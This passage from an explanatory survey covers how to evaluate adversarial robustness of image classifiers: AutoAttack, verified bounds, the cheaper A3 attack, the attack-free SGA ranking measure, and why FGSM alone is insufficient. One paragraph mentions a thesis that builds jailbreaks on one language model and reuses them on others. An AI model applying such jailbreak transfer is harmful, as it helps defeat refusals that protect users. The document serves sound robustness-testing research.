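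No single attack lowers the accuracy of Wang and Zhang's network below 29.10 percent, but accuracy drops to 26.93 percent if an image counts as correct only when the network classifies it correctly under every attack. FAB and the DLR attack evidently fool the network on somewhat different images, although their totals are almost the same.

Croce and Hein also tested six models with random components, three of them at two budgets. Where the randomness had a large effect, they averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step. They classified each adversarial example five times, because an image that fools a random model once may not fool it again. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests and more than 10 points lower in seven. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. It can miss weaknesses that an attack adapted to the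 defence would find.

### Where a proof replaces an attack

A formal verifier tries to prove that no perturbation in the box changes the model's answer, and each image for which it succeeds raises a lower bound on robust accuracy. Attacks lower the upper bound, and the true value lies between the two.

Croce and Hein's study includes an MNIST network trained to make verification possible. At a budget of 0.3, its verified accuracy is 93.32 percent, which is a lower bound on its robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96 percent, which is an upper bound, so only about 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. The attack in the network's original paper had left accuracy at 96.38 percent, with about 240 more images classified correctly than under AutoAttack.

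This network also complicates one of the tests for masked gradients. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 93.97 percent, while the best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack reduced it only to 94.88 percent. By Carlini and colleagues' rule, that difference points to masked gradients, yet the proof shows that the network is very robust. A successful gradient-free attack can therefore show that the gradient attacks were incomplete, but whether the robustness is false depends on how much accuracy remains.

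Verification had serious limits when Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019. It usually worked only for networks designed for it, and checking other networks, even modest ones, often took too much computation. Provable defences also tended to be much less robust than the best unproven ones appeared to be. A proof covers only the images someone has checked, so it gives no guarantee for new images.

### Cheaper attacks that still give an upper bound

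An evaluator can save computation and still get an upper bound on robust accuracy if the only possible mistake is missing a vulnerable image. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses this property in an attack called A3. A3 takes sign steps like PGD but uses more carefully chosen starting points and stops attacking images on which the model seems hard to fool.

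A3 finds a starting point by giving each class a random weight and taking a few sign steps that raise the weighted sum of the class scores. It then runs the main attack from there. After the first round, it favours weights with the same signs as those that led to successful attacks. On some models, the successful starts tended to raise the true class's score, which seems the wrong way to begin an attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that gradient masking may be the reason.

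At the start of each round, A3 ranks the images by their loss and drops those with the lowest. It drops 10 percent in the second round and 20 percent in the third. The share keeps rising to 90 percent, then rises more slowly to 97 percent. The images that remain get more steps per round, up to a limit of 50. A dropped image counts as robust, so dropping one too early can only make the final accuracy too high.

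Liu and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 47 defended models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A3 reduced accuracy further on every model, by about 0.1 points on average, with 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. On one large CIFAR-10 network, A3 reduced accuracy to 65.78 percent with 2.2 million backward passes, while AutoAttack used 12.9 million to reduce it to 65.88 percent.

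A3 saves less computation over AutoAttack on models that are hard to evaluate. On one such network, it used only about a third fewer backward passes. The network's accuracy was 66.72 percent under 100 steps of PGD, 36.45 percent under AutoAttack and 36.21 percent under A3, so an evaluator who stopped at PGD to save time would have overestimated its robust accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

These results weaken the argument for using FGSM to save compute. An evaluator without enough compute for the full AutoAttack ensemble can still run a multi-step attack that needs less compute and gives nearly the same robustness estimate.

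### Ranking models without attacking them

When an evaluator only needs to rank established models by robustness, PGD is often good enough. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, ranked 14 ImageNet classifiers under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 and compared the order with RobustBench's AutoAttack results at 4/255. The two orders disagreed on only three of the 91 pairs. Closely matched models can still swap ranks, as LIET and averaged PGD training did in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

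Wang and colleagues also propose structural gradient alignment (SGA), a measure that involves no attack. The idea is that a robust model's gradient tends to follow the visible structure of an image, while a weaker model's gradient looks more fragmented. SGA computes one input gradient and keeps only the signs of its entries, or of the larger ones. It then smooths the image and the sign map, finds the edges in each, and scores how well the edges match. A model's score is its average over a few images, which don't need labels or any connection to the model's task.

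If SGA keeps every sign, it starts with the same information as an FGSM step. FGSM adds those signs to the image and checks the model's answer, whereas SGA treats them as a picture.

Wang and colleagues tested SGA on 38 systems in four groups, including ordinary classifiers and models that answer questions about images. Each test used ten random public images. Without any information about the models' robustness, SGA ranked an average of 83.72 percent of pairs in the same order as PGD. Agreement was highest, at 96 to 97 percent, for classifiers tested under an l2 limit. It was 70 to 76 percent for the question-answering models, a group of only five.

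When Wang and colleagues shuffled the positions of the gradient entries, average agreement fell to 62.08 percent, so the spatial pattern carries much of the information. Choosing the best settings for each set of images would have given 97.82 percent, but that requires already knowing the correct order.

FGSM agreed with the attack-based order on only 47.83 percent of pairs in the same test, which seems worse than guessing. This comparison probably understates how well FGSM could rank the classifiers on a full test set. If its score is the share of ten images still classified correctly after the attack, it can take only 11 values, so some of the 14 classifiers must tie. Wang and colleagues count ties as disagreements. The result shows that ten images are too few for ranking models by FGSM accuracy.

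SGA doesn't bound robust accuracy from below or above, because a high score doesn't prove that any image is safe and a low score doesn't produce an adversarial example. It also depends on the gradient at the clean image, which is what makes FGSM unreliable on models with masked gradients. The networks that Wang and Zhang trained on single-step attacks would therefore be a hard test for it. Wang and colleagues recommend using SGA as a first stage before full attacks or formal certification, and say that a general theoretical link between alignment and robustness is still an open problem.

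### When a faster evaluation is enough

Computing time is a constraint for large models. Wang and colleagues report that AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours on one H100 GPU to test a single large ImageNet model on 1,000 images. FGSM took 19.4 seconds to test 14 models on ten images each, or roughly 1/140 of the time per image and model, although the models differ in size.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that existing attacks and defences take too much computation to apply easily to large models. To make evaluation faster, Lin creates jailbreaks (inputs that make a language model give answers it should refuse) on one model and reuses them on others. The thesis finds that such attacks often transfer poorly because they depend too closely on the first model. Finding vulnerable models this way takes less computation,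 but a model that resists a reused attack may still be vulnerable to one made for it. The thesis therefore supports faster searches for weaknesses but gives no reason to use FGSM accuracy as an estimate of robust accuracy.

A fast test is easiest to defend when the model fails it. If a developer claims 60 percent robust accuracy and FGSM reduces accuracy to 20 percent on the same images at the same budget, the claim is false, and no further attack is needed to show it. Fast tests are also reasonable for choosing which of many checkpoints to examine more closely, as long as the evaluator includes some PGD runs and tests the final choice thoroughly.

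A published claim of robustness needs more than a single-step attack, because an attacker may spend more time than the evaluator did. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.
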